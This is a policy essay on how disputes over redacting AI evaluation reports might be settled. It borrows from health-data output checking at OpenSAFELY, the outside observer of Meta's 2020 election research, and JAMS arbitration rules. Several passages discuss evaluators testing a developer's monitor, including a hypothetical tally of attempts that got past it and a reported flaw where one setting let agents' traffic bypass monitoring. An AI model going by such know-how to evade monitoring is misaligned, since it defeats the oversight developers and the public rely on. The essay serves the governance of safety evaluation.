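Researchers who analyse confidential health records in Britain work in a secure environment, and output checkers decide which results may leave it. The checkers often decide within a week, whereas historians may wait ten years for ISCAP to rule on a document. The checkers are quick because they consider only whether a result could reveal protected information, such as a fact about a particular patient, and not whether it is right or whether anyone will dislike it. An arbiter for AI evaluation disputes could borrow much of this procedure, although a trade secret is harder to recognise than a small count in a table. At OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on patients' records in England, the government must still approve a paper after the checkers have released its results.

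### How a result leaves OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY lets researchers study general practitioners' patient records. The Bennett Institute, a research group at Oxford University, leads the work on the software. NHS England, which runs the health service, is the data controller, so it is legally responsible for how OpenSAFELY uses the data. According to OpenSAFELY, researchers write their code using dummy data, and the platform then runs the code on the real records. The researchers see only the resulting tables and graphs.

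Before asking for a release, researchers must hide small counts, round the others and look for anything else that might identify someone. They then fill in a form explaining what each file shows and how they have protected it. Under OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*, two trained checkers examine the files independently and give each one a verdict.

| Verdict | Reason | What happens next |
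|---|---|---|
| Approve | The file is safe | It can leave once both checkers approve |
| Approve subject to change | The file is of a permitted kind but still has a disclosure problem | The researcher fixes the problem and resubmits the file |
| Reject | Files of this kind may not leave, such as figures for a single GP practice | It stays inside |

OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* requires checkers who refuse a file to explain why and, where appropriate, suggest how to make it safe. Researchers who repeatedly submit unsafe files can lose access to the service.

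The checkers are experienced data scientists. The core team works at the Bennett Institute, and others have come from the University of Bristol and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Specialists from the University of the West of England (UWE) train them to judge statistical risk and deal with researchers unhappy about a refusal. According to the Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service*, they must then pass an assessment in which they review sample requests and answer an essay question.

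The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) explains that checkers have no direct access to patient records. They see the same results as the researcher, along with the counts behind any graph or average. This is usually enough because the main danger in a table is a small number, which the checker can see.

Output checking is fast. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) covers 447 requests made between July 2021 and October 2022. Checkers answered 91% of them within seven days and 49% within two. When they timed 75 reviews, about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than half an hour. The seven-day figure measures the time to a reply, so researchers who have to make changes wait longer for the release. OpenSAFELY now aims to reply within five working days.

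Most refusals are over problems that the researcher can usually fix while keeping the finding. OpenSAFELY attributes about 30% of refusals to unrounded counts, 25% to poor explanations and 20% to small counts that the researcher did not hide properly. A developer that objects to a paragraph in an evaluator's report may want the finding itself removed, which makes a compromise harder.

### Recovering a hidden number

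Suppose a researcher counts the patients who reacted badly to a drug and finds 120 in one age group, 43 in another and 3 in the last, a total of 166. Someone who knows the area might be able to identify the three. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* tells researchers to redact any result based on seven people or fewer, so the 3 must be redacted. If the researcher removes only that number, anyone can recover it by subtracting the other two from the total (166 − 120 − 43 = 3).

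The researcher therefore has to change something else as well.

| What the researcher does | What readers see | What readers can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Hides only the 3 | 120, 43, hidden; total 166 | The hidden count is 3 |
| Also hides the 43 | 120, hidden, hidden; total 166 | The two hidden counts add up to 46 |
| Merges the two smaller groups | 120, 46; total 166 | The merged group has 46 people |
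| Leaves the 3 out of the total | 120, 43, hidden; total 163 | Nothing more, unless the true total appears elsewhere |
| Hides the 3 and rounds the rest to the nearest 5 | 120, 45, hidden; total 165 | The hidden count is between 0 and 6 |

The *Data suppression standard* from FACS NSW, an Australian state's family services department, recommends merging the two groups. This hides the difference between them but keeps the total accurate. Hiding a second number keeps the groups separate but may leave clues to the hidden counts. *Producing Safe Tables* warns that readers can often work out a range for a hidden count, and that a narrow range may reveal almost as much as the number itself.

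Rounding works because each published figure could stand for several real ones. The 120 could be anything from 118 to 122, the 45 from 43 to 47, and the 165 from 163 to 167. The hidden count could therefore be as high as 167 − 118 − 43 = 6, or as low as zero. Readers familiar with OpenSAFELY's rule already know that a hidden count is seven or less, so they learn very little from the subtraction.

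Readers can also compare one table with another. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* warns that rerunning a study may give slightly different numbers, because patients move or doctors add to old records. If the 43 became 44, readers would learn that one more person had joined the group. Checkers cannot look up all the public information that someone might combine with a new table. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023) began to require rounding as well as the removal of small counts, and raised the threshold to seven.

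Large counts can be revealing too. Safe Researcher Training (2025), a British course for users of secure environments, teaches researchers to check tables of counts for "class disclosure", where a table reveals something about everyone in a group. If all 43 patients in one age group had needed surgery, anyone who knew a friend was among them could tell that the friend had had surgery.

An evaluator's report can reveal a redacted figure in the same way. For example, an evaluator might make 500 attempts to get past a developer's monitor and report that it blocked 410 at once and flagged another 65 later. If the developer redacts the number that the monitor missed, readers can still subtract to find that it missed 25, or 5%. The figure might also appear in a chart, in the summary or in a document that the developer itself published.

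To protect the 25, the developer would also have to ask for the removal of the 65 or the 500, though neither is sensitive alone. That request could be genuine, or it could be an excuse to cut more of an embarrassing result. Someone trained as an output checker could test whether the extra removal is necessary by trying to calculate the 25 from the remaining figures. The parties could also combine two of the numbers and report that the monitor blocked 410 attempts at once, while the other 90 either triggered a later warning or escaped. Readers would still learn that the monitor failed to block 18% of the attempts immediately.

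### Why checkers ignore the conclusion

*Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) advises checkers to judge disclosure risk, not the quality of the research. A checker who notices a mistake can mention it, but the researcher decides what to publish. The paper adds that government departments, which may be sensitive about results or comments on their work, sometimes expect checkers to review quality too.

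Separating the check for disclosure risk from judgments of statistical quality makes it harder to block an unwelcome result. If checkers could refuse a table because its statistics were weak, a department that disliked the table would have a reason to call them weak. If checkers could consider only disclosure risk, the department would have to show how the table could identify someone, and a checker could examine that claim. Requiring an arbiter in a dispute over AI evaluation findings to assume that the disputed finding is true would have the same benefit.

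An independent checker may still be applying rules that are not neutral. OpenSAFELY forbids the release of results that could identify a patient, a GP practice or a local authority. A researcher who found that one practice was treating its patients badly could not name it, however fair the checkers were. Similarly, even a neutral arbiter could not release Transluce's results about OpenAI's internal models, because Transluce's agreement forbids it.

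Checkers do sometimes consider how important a result is. Most UK environments let researchers ask for an exception to a numerical rule if a result is safe and important. For example, a count of five might be harmless if it describes a large, anonymous population and matters to the study. Green and colleagues do not suggest that importance could justify identifying a patient. HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs*, from the national institute for health data research, describes the approach more loosely as balancing the risk of disclosure against the usefulness of the result. An arbiter for AI evaluation findings would have to go further, because a passage could contain a real secret that readers also need.

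Green and colleagues warn that checkers may be too protective, which irritates researchers and deprives the public of useful results. Checkers are tempted to refuse because releasing a patient's details could cause a scandal, while refusing a safe table mostly causes extra work. An arbiter of disputes over AI evaluation findings would be similarly tempted to side with the developer, since the public could see a leak but not a harmless paragraph that the arbiter had kept secret.

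Output checkers also prefer to check statistics separately from the paper, because someone who reads the whole paper may start to review its argument. This would be harder with an AI report, because the number that reveals a redacted figure might be twenty pages away and the checker would need the full text to find it.

### Who the checkers work for

At OpenSAFELY, the checkers are themselves researchers who use the platform. The Bennett Institute helps to run the service, carries out research on it and supplies the core team that decides which outputs may leave the platform. Checkers could be lenient with colleagues or harsh on rivals, but Green et al. considered this risk and found little evidence of it. Their research experience also helps checkers understand what researchers are trying to show and suggest a safer way to show it.

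Other environments separate the roles even less. HDR UK's *Trusted Research Environments* (2020) notes that many secure environments belong to the same organisation as the data's custodian, and that the data engineer, who loads and removes data, may also check outputs. Such an engineer knows the data well but works for the organisation that a leak, and perhaps a finding, would embarrass.

An output checker can also have a conflict of interest that favors publication. Instructions from ICODA (2021), an international alliance for COVID-19 data, let a project's principal investigator or workspace administrator carry out the disclosure review. The reviewer described the checks in an email and confirmed that the output contained no identifiable data. A principal investigator who wanted to publish would have had a reason to find the output safe. A similar arrangement for AI evaluations would let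 the evaluator's own director decide whether a passage revealed the developer's secrets.

### When the data owner must also approve

OpenSAFELY's checkers decide whether a result may leave the secure environment, but researchers need another approval before they can publish it. Under a December 2024 plan, NHS England, the data controller, would make the final decision. OpenSAFELY's *The Clinical DATAPAST Function* describes how two advisers with clinical expertise would first comment on the paper, normally within two to four weeks. NHS England would then typically take another two weeks. It would mainly check that the researchers had done what they proposed in their application, but it could also decide how to act on "contentious" information, such as a finding that might affect patient safety.

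The process has since changed. Under OpenSAFELY's *Publication of results policy*, updated in March 2026, two members of the Bennett Institute review each paper first, for now. The project's leader must respond to their comments but may reject their suggestions. The paper then goes to the Department of Health and Social Care for formal approval. The same rule covers conference slides and preprints, and researchers who change an approved paper must submit it again.

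There are good reasons for a second review. GPs share their patients' records on the understanding that researchers will use them for an approved purpose, and the GP profession also wanted conclusions about clinical policy to be supported by the data. But the second reviewers assess a paper's conclusions, which output checkers deliberately do not. NHS England runs services that the research may criticise, and the department is responsible for health policy, so their position is closer to a developer's than to an output checker's. The 2026 policy does not limit the department's grounds for refusal, though having the power to refuse doesn't mean that either body has used it to bury an unwelcome result.

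Under the 2024 plan, OpenSAFELY would publish the advisers' comments and the researchers' replies whatever NHS England decided, a safeguard that AI contracts could copy. If NHS England refused a paper that the advisers had supported, outsiders could ask why. The comments would not reproduce large parts of the paper, so OpenSAFELY could publish them without releasing the disputed results. OpenSAFELY's *Contributorship and content guidance* also suggests wording that tells readers of a published paper about the review by the institute and the department.

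Green and colleagues would prefer outside bodies such as data owners to advise without a veto. If an owner insists on a veto, they would ask what it is checking for. An owner worried about confidentiality should explain what the checkers are missing, and if it has secret knowledge that they lack, the checkers should be trained in it. A similar approach could be used with a developer that claims only its own engineers can recognise a trade secret. The engineers could explain the secret to a neutral checker, who would then judge the passage. The developer would no longer judge its own case, but it would have to trust the checker with the explanation.

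They also recommend agreeing a strict response time with the outside body and recording its delays separately. An AI arbiter could do the same, so readers would know whether a late report had been waiting for the developer, the evaluator or the arbiter.

### The 2024 workshop

Twenty-one people who help to run output checking met for three days in March 2024 to compare their methods. They came from organisations including OpenSAFELY and the Office for National Statistics. *Output checking retreat* (Green and Ritchie, 2024) reports that the organisers had wanted each organisation to review its process and present a plan for improving it, but this proved too ambitious. Participants found it most useful to meet others who did the same job. One had learned checking as something "done this way like it had always been done" and now saw that checkers could change it.

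Green and colleagues, whose guide grew out of the workshop, favour having two people check each output, with the second checking only what the first has approved. This saves time, but they admit that the second checker may trust the first too much. OpenSAFELY's independent reviews reduce that risk but take more work.

They also explain how to set a deadline when a few cases are much harder than the rest. Suppose checkers can clear 85% of requests in one day and another 10% in three days, while the last 5% need new thinking and could take any length of time. The service should promise a response within three days, and in that response warn the researcher if a difficult case will take longer. A longer deadline for everyone would tend to slow the easy cases, because people use the time they have. An arbiter could likewise rule on simple redactions within days and set a separate date for a dispute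 that needs an outside expert.

Green and colleagues point out that the law rarely requires output checking. Secure research environments do it partly because researchers make mistakes, and partly because a reputation for careful checking persuades data owners to hand over their data. AI developers might respond the same way. A company that trusted the checker to catch accidental leaks might let evaluators see more and have less reason to demand approval of the whole report.

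### Semi-automated checking

*Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes a set of tools that do the routine part of a checker's job. A researcher replaces an ordinary command for making a table with SACRO's version. The software produces the table and compares it with the secure environment's limits, such as the smallest permitted count. It can hide the cells that break a limit and recalculate the totals, which prevents the subtraction in the example above. The researcher can also ask for an exception and give a reason. A human checker then sees the table, the warnings and the request on one screen.

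The Grampian Data Safe Haven, a secure environment in Scotland, tried SACRO on outputs from past projects that its staff had already checked. It found the software as accurate as a human checker, though its account gives no error rates. It also wanted SACRO to cover more types of analysis.

SACRO's automated checking is not intended to replace human checkers. According to SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), two members of staff typically check each output, and in some environments clearance can take ten days. Automation would leave staff more time for complicated cases. The statement also recommends that environments monitor the errors of both people and software. This would be difficult for redactions in AI reports at present, because there is no agreed set of correct decisions to compare them with.

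### Who hears an appeal

HDR UK's principles require secure environments to provide an appeals process for decisions on releasing data. They make the data engineer responsible for this process and do not name an independent body to hear the appeals. In HDR UK's scheme, the data engineer's role may also include output checking. Unless an environment arranges something better, the person who refused to release a table could also be in charge of the appeal.

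Under OpenSAFELY's policy on permitted outputs, researchers get an explanation and perhaps some advice, but no separate appeal. Green and colleagues recommend that junior checkers pass difficult outputs to senior ones, and that services record every decision in case someone complains. A senior colleague may well correct a junior's mistake, but if the whole secure environment is too cautious, its senior staff probably are too.

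Researchers can often manage without an independent appeal, because a table that fails the check can pass once a few numbers are rounded. An evaluator has less room to compromise. If the disputed sentence is "the monitor can be switched off by any employee", there may be no wording that keeps the finding and satisfies the developer. The evaluator would then need to appeal to someone outside the developer.

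### Where the comparison breaks down

Output checkers can decide many cases by comparing counts with a numerical limit. The choice of limit is partly discretionary. OpenSAFELY redacts counts of seven or fewer, while UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* rules out any count below ten, including zero. But once an environment has chosen its limit, two checkers should agree on whether a count of three can be released. Trade secrets have no similar numerical limit. Whether a description of a training method would help a competitor depends on what that competitor already knows, and two honest experts might disagree.

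A checker of AI evaluation findings would need to see more than OpenSAFELY's checkers, who can judge a table without opening a patient's record. Someone judging a sentence about a monitor might need to know how the monitor works, what the developer has already published and whether it has fixed the flaw. Each extra document would make the ruling better informed but also give the checker more to leak.

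Even output checkers have trouble with material other than tables. Green and colleagues found few guidelines for qualitative material, and much of an evaluator's report consists of interviews, descriptions and extracts of agents' reasoning. Machine learning models are difficult too, because a model can retain details about the people in its training data. Experts broadly agree on which models are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, but most models probably fall somewhere in between.

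SACRO's tools run attacks on such models that could extract information about the training data, and produce a report on the risk, which staff or outside experts use to make a decision. An arbiter could test a redacted evaluation report in a similar way, by giving it to an engineer who does not know the secret and asking what the engineer can work out. If a capable engineer learned nothing useful, the developer's objection would look weaker, though a rival with other information might still learn more.

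Output checkers rarely have to ask whether a privacy concern is sincere, because the patients whose privacy is at risk usually have no stake in whether a study's conclusion is favourable. An arbiter has more reason to suspect a developer's claims of confidentiality, since the developer benefits from a favourable evaluation.

Output checkers get far more practice than arbiters of publication disputes would. OpenSAFELY's checkers handled more than 40 requests a month by late 2022, which gave them many chances to notice common mistakes and improve their rules. Evaluators publish far fewer embedded assessments, and the disputes over them may have little in common.

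An output checker could still review some parts of an AI report. The checker could look for customers' names, passwords and personal details, confirm that the evaluator had kept to an agreed limit on extracts, and test whether readers could work out a redacted figure. Doing this before a dispute reached an arbiter would leave the arbiter fewer passages to read. These checks would have settled little about the flaw that METR found at Anthropic, where changing one setting let agents' traffic bypass monitoring. A checker could have removed the setting's name, but a security expert would still have had to judge whether an attacker could find the setting from the rest of the description.

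## The outside observer of Meta's 2020 election study

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent three years watching academics and Meta employees study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election, so that he could report publicly on the process. He saw far more of the research than an output checker, who reviews one result at a time and can block its release, but he had no power to block anything. The academics controlled what their papers said, and Wagner judged the work trustworthy. But he did not consider the project a model for others, because Meta controlled the data and decided which experiments were possible. In 2024, critics added that Meta had changed Facebook's feed in the middle of one experiment.

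### The terms

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the project in August 2020. Seventeen academics would work with the company's own researchers. Two of them, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the group and chose the other fifteen. Both chaired committees at Social Science One, an organisation that arranges for academics to study company data.

According to Facebook (2020), the company could review each paper before publication and remove confidential or personally identifiable information, but it could not approve or reject the paper. The announcement did not name anyone to decide whether a passage was confidential, so a dispute about this would have had no neutral judge.

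The academics had strong rights over everything else in the text, and Meta could not block any result. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) state in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, one of the project's first four papers, that the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and controlled the data analysis decisions and the manuscript.

| Matter | Who had the last word? |
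|---|---|
| Analysis plan | Lead academic authors |
| Choice of methods | Academics, after discussion with Meta's researchers |
| Wording and conclusions | Lead academic authors |
| Privacy and legal objections | Meta |
| Which changes to Facebook or Instagram to test | Meta could refuse |
| Access to raw data | Meta |
| Order in which to write the papers | Both sides, with Meta guiding the discussion |

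The academics took no money from Meta. The company paid for the study itself, including the survey contractors, Tucker told NDTV. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, carried out six rounds of surveys between September 2020 and February 2021, according to its *2020 Election Research Project*.

Under the terms Social Science One published, only Facebook employees could handle private data, and the academics would see versions that protected users' privacy. Wagner later explained that the academics checked the code and sometimes watched over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it. Unlike in most of their work, they did not have the data on their own computers.

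The team also registered its hypotheses and how it would test them before the data became available, and released this plan when the paper came out. Readers could then compare the plan with the paper and notice if a planned result was missing. Nyhan and colleagues, for instance, had registered eight main measures of political attitudes. They reduced the share of content that Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources to 36.2% of views, compared with 53.7% in the control group, and found no measurable effect on any of the eight. If they had found an effect on one measure and Meta had persuaded them to leave it out, readers could have seen from the plan that it was missing.

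AI evaluators could also register their tests in advance. An evaluator that registered ten tests of a developer's monitor and reported nine would have to explain why the tenth was missing, even if the developer had removed the result for a good reason. But the evaluator would not have to explain the absence of a test that was never registered.

### What Wagner could see and say

Facebook said it had invited Wagner to be the independent observer. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) lists his appointment among the academics' safeguards, so both sides may have helped choose him. The announcement ruled out pay for the academics but did not specify who, if anyone, would pay Wagner. An observer of an AI evaluation should disclose this, since readers will rely on the observer's independence from both sides.

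Wagner joined in June 2020, while the team was rushing to design the studies before the election. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with Wagner, includes figures from his own article: 350 online meetings, two days of in-person meetings and 41 interviews with the two research teams, for more than 500 hours of observation in all. He read emails, drafts, the project's governing documents and the journals' reviews. He also attended some of the academics' private meetings, but he does not describe attending equivalent meetings inside Meta.

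Wagner called himself an "independent arbiter of the project". He meant that he would judge whether Meta had steered the academics towards results it preferred and whether they had kept to their own rules. He had no vote on a paper and could not order Meta to hand over data.

Facebook had asked him to publish an account once the project was complete. His article, "Independence by Permission", came out in *Science* in July 2023 alongside the first papers, with at least 13 more still to come. Readers therefore had his assessment when the findings got the most attention, but it came too late to change how the team had produced them.

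### The disagreements he recorded

None of the disagreements Wagner described to Hendrix was about removing a passage from a draft. The academics' rights over the text may have discouraged Meta from trying. Meta may also have had less reason to fight over the text because it had already limited the papers' topics.

In the clearest example, the lead academics on one *Science* paper wanted user-level data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After the journal had accepted the paper, one of the academics said it was a pity they had not had the data. A Meta researcher replied that network data would have been possible. When the academic objected that Meta had said no, the researcher explained that another of the project's papers was using a different kind of network data.

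Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what else they knew. An academic who asked for the wrong dataset might hear only "no". But he saw Meta's researchers freely offer suggestions about methods, and the academics chose which to accept.

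Some of the academics had also wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarization or helped people believe true things. Meta allowed experiments that removed or rearranged existing features, such as asking people to leave Facebook for a while or showing them posts in chronological order, but it did not let the academics design new ones. The project therefore could not find out whether new features would make Facebook better, and the right to publish could not make up for the missing experiments.

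The order of the papers caused another problem. Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments on users' feeds to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first. This was reasonable, because experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to interest a leading journal, but it also meant that the first headlines would probably suit Meta. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, which reproduces part of a news report from *Science*, Wagner explains how a suspicious reader might see this: the "big splash" would be that Facebook did too little harm to need new regulation. He did not claim to know that this was Meta's motive.

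Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, had written a statement presenting the papers as more evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. Meta wanted to release it before the papers appeared, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. Wagner thought parts of the statement went beyond the evidence, and the editors of *Science* also objected to it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Meta asked *Science* to add a question mark to its presentation of the research, to suggest that the matter was unsettled, and *Science* refused.

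Stroud and Tucker had no power over Clegg's statement but still got it delayed, probably because Meta needed their goodwill for the remaining papers. An embedded evaluator might have similar leverage if a developer wanted to advertise the evaluator's visit. Stroud and Tucker's leverage ended once the papers were out. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) cited Wagner's presence, quoted his summary of the findings and said that the academics had enjoyed "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

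### Independence by permission

Wagner found the studies rigorous, carefully checked, transparent and ethical, and thought the academics could not have done the work without Meta. But he argued that their independence was "by permission from Meta", so the project was not a model for future collaborations.

Wagner measured the project against several conditions for independent research. It failed on funding, because Meta paid for the study, and on access to raw data. It did better on understanding how the company works. The academics learned a great deal about what Meta stores and how, though Wagner doubted that they had learned everything. Meta's influence over the order of the papers also counted against the project. He concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", according to press clippings from the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

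Wagner even had doubts about the academics refusing payment. They could afford to work unpaid because their universities gave them the means to hire research assistants and a public relations firm. Experts at poorer institutions or in other countries often could not. Small AI evaluators would have the same difficulty, and a rule against accepting a developer's money would leave the work to evaluators with other funding.

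Two features of the project soften his criticism. Some of the academics had criticised Facebook for years, so the team was not made up only of the company's allies. Until shortly before publication, Meta employees outside the research team were also not supposed to see the results, which limited executives' opportunity to press for changes. The team later relaxed this rule because the papers were taking so long. Academics could then present unpublished findings at conferences after a privacy review, and Meta's researchers could share them inside the company.

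### The feed that changed during the experiment

One of the 2023 papers in *Science*, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which the researchers gave to some users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

A year later, *Science* published a letter from critics who argued that the algorithmic feed in this comparison had not been the usual one. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. They had warned only that results might differ under another ranking system.

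Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect from a separate set of Facebook data. From 3 November, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. They concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of the 40.9%.

For a rough estimate of how much, suppose the chronological feed showed 100 untrustworthy posts and an algorithmic feed of the same length showed 59. If the emergency changes had cut untrustworthy posts in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment, and had no effect on the chronological one, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). The difference between the feeds would then be 22%, not 41%. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after 3 November. Allowing for that, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 68, a difference of 32%. In both versions the algorithmic feed still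 shows fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological one, but by a smaller margin. These figures are only illustrative, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election rumours could have distorted the 24% figure.

The timing of the changes is also unclear. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 measures, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One measure reduced the reach of posts with keywords about voter fraud and ended on 30 November. Meta withdrew others in early December, so the comparison feed may have changed several times within three months.

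Jackson reports that the original study's researchers stood by their process and results and noted that they had described their findings more cautiously than Meta did. Meta said that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions at the time and had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story reproduced in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, thought no correction was warranted, but he published an editorial so that people who cited the paper would know of the concerns.

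Even if Meta's reply is true, the problem may remain. If the academics knew the details, they were free to include them, and Meta could have objected only on grounds of confidentiality. If they knew only that Meta was taking emergency steps, they could not have told readers when the feed changed or by how much. The right to publish without approval could not help authors who lacked the information or did not see that it mattered.

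Registered plans did not help either, because they bound only the researchers. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a platform could alter its algorithm to look better while someone is studying it. They do not accuse Meta of doing this in 2020, when it had an obvious reason to act against election lies. AI developers will also have good reasons to change their systems during an assessment. Anthropic took less than a day to fix one of the monitoring bugs that METR found, and a miss rate measured the week before would have been for a different version of the monitor. An evaluator's contract could require the developer to keep a dated list of such changes and let the evaluator publish it with sensitive details removed.

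Heiss and Freiling add that a company can shape results by supplying its own definitions along with the data. Nyhan and colleagues relied on Facebook's list of repeat sources of misinformation and on its software for labeling users as liberal or conservative. They tested the political labels, but outsiders without the underlying data would struggle to try different ones. Similarly, an AI developer that decides which logs count as "agent activity" could influence a miss rate before the evaluator calculates it.

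### An observer in a redaction dispute

Suppose a developer first says that a monitor's reported miss rate is wrong and then, after the evaluator proves it right, says it is a trade secret. An arbiter who received only the final objection and the disputed page might never learn of the first objection. An observer who attended the meetings could report both, which would help readers or an arbiter judge whether the developer sincerely considered the number a secret.

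The observer might also notice things that never become a dispute, such as the caution METR admitted to in its drafting. An observer could see an evaluator drop a paragraph before the developer asked, and could publish that fact without fear of losing the next evaluation. But people can avoid an observer by having the awkward conversation elsewhere. Wagner's account of the network data shows another limit, since he watched for 500 hours without learning what Meta's researchers had known.

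The observer could call the redaction unjustified, but the miss rate would stay out of the report. Readers might give the observer's opinion more weight than the evaluator's, because the observer would have no stake in the report. A developer willing to accept some bad publicity could still ignore that opinion.

Wagner seems to have been free to write what he thought. Facebook reserved no right in its announcement to review his account, and he could describe how people had worked together without revealing users' data. But an observer inside an AI company would learn how its monitoring works and where it fails, so the developer would probably ask to redact the observer's report too. The observer would have no more power to refuse than the evaluator had.

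## Commercial arbitration with appointed technical experts

Wagner could criticise Meta but had no power to overrule it. A developer and an evaluator can give an outsider that power by signing a contract that sends their disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision the courts will generally enforce. JAMS, a US company that provides arbitrators and mediators, has rules for disputes involving AI. Experts can inspect a developer's system under these rules but can't take anything away. However, a case can last more than five months, and both sides must keep the ruling secret, so a contract about redactions would have to change both terms. The announced terms of the 2026 evaluation agreements don't mention arbitration.

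### How a contract binds both sides

Arbitration requires both sides' consent. Businesses often include an arbitration clause in their original contract, but the American Arbitration Association's *How Arbitration and Mediation Can Help Resolve Commercial Disputes* explains that they can also agree to arbitrate after a dispute begins. An evaluator should get the clause in advance, because a developer that has already read a damaging draft has little reason to let an outsider release it.

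The model clause from JAMS (2024) sends all disputes "arising out of or relating to" a contract to mediation and, if that fails, to binding arbitration. A developer that copied this clause into an evaluation agreement would open its redactions to arbitration, even if nobody had considered them at the time. If the developer argued that the clause didn't cover redactions, the arbitrator would decide that question too.

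Once JAMS opens the case, neither side can leave without the other's agreement, although a party can drop its own claim. If the developer did not attend the hearing, the arbitrator could continue without it but would still need evidence before ruling against it. The decision, called an award, normally comes with brief written reasons. The arbitrator can order a party to do what it promised, and so could order a developer to permit publication of a passage.

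If the developer still refused, the evaluator could ask a court to enter judgment on the award, and the developer would be defying the court if it continued to refuse. Under the JAMS rules, both sides consent in advance to the entry of judgment. US federal or state arbitration law governs the court proceedings, and the New York Convention, an international treaty, generally makes awards enforceable abroad, which would help a British evaluator in a dispute with an American developer.

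Awards are subject to only "a very limited court review", according to JAMS's *Request for Information* (2026). The loser therefore can't expect a judge to reconsider whether a disputed passage was a secret, and JAMS's own appeal procedure is available only if both sides agree to it. This finality suits an evaluator whose report is going out of date, but an arbitrator's mistake could expose a real secret. Under the rules, an award normally becomes final for court purposes 14 days after the parties receive it. A contract could forbid publication until then to give the developer time to go to court.

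### Emergency orders

A party that can't wait for an arbitrator can ask JAMS for an emergency arbitrator, and JAMS usually appoints one within 24 hours. The emergency arbitrator sets a timetable within about two business days and can issue an order if the party shows that it would otherwise suffer immediate loss or damage.

Developers would usually find this easier to show than evaluators would. A developer could argue that attackers would exploit an unfixed flaw as soon as they read about it. An evaluator that wanted to publish at once would have to show that waiting would cause harm, and an order letting it publish would effectively end the dispute. Emergency arbitrators would probably keep most disputed passages out until the full ruling. That is reasonable if the ruling comes within days, but much less so if it takes months.

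### What the protective order covers

A standard protective order applies to every case under the AI rules unless the parties agree on another. Under the version JAMS attached to the rules, each side may use material it receives in the case only for that case. Trade secrets and similar material can be marked "highly confidential", which generally means that the other side's lawyers and outside experts can see them but its own staff cannot.

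This could put an evaluator at a disadvantage. If a developer submits a technical explanation of why a paragraph would help its competitors, the evaluator's lawyers could read the explanation, but the researchers who wrote the paragraph might not be allowed to, even though they would be best able to spot an exaggeration. The order doesn't cover information the evaluator already had, such as the paragraph itself, but the evaluation contract would still restrict that information.

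The order also has a procedure for challenging a confidentiality label, which an evaluation contract could adapt for redactions. The two sides have seven days to talk. The challenger then has seven days to draft a joint letter to the arbitrator, and the party that applied the label has another seven to add its side. If that party misses its deadline, the label lapses. Otherwise the material stays protected until the arbitrator rules. Under the same procedure, a developer would lose any redaction it didn't defend on time. The contract would have to state that the evaluator could then publish the passage, because removing a label in a JAMS case doesn't permit publication.

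### The expert and the secure environment

Under Rule 16.1, a party that has to produce its AI system, or related materials such as training data, makes them available to experts in a secure environment that it sets up. The experts may not remove anything. If both parties ask, the arbitrator appoints an expert, looking first at a list JAMS maintains. The appointed expert writes a report answering the arbitrator's questions and can testify at the hearing.

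The original rule, from April 2024, gave the parties less control. In *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?*, Winter-Barker (2024) objected that a party could not choose its own expert on the system without the other side's agreement, and that neither the party nor its lawyers would see the system. Since June 2024, according to JAMS's summary of revisions (2024), the arbitrator has appointed experts at the parties' joint request. The new wording seems to let each party send its own expert, but either party can block the appointment of a neutral one by refusing to join the request. The parties could avoid this by making the joint request in their evaluation contract.

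JAMS has been slow to assemble its list of experts. Its *Dispute Resolution in the AI Age* acknowledged that the list was still unpublished and that parties had to find their own experts. In June 2026, two years after revising the rules, JAMS invited AI specialists to submit information by 1 October, but did not offer them contracts. Experts must be independent of the parties, and JAMS won't accept applicants who have a case pending before it or whose employers do. This would exclude the staff of a developer with a current JAMS case, but not necessarily someone who hopes to work for that developer.

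METR found a flaw at Anthropic where changing one setting let agents bypass monitoring. An expert working inside Anthropic's environment could have checked whether the company had fixed the flaw and then tested whether METR's description was enough to find the setting.

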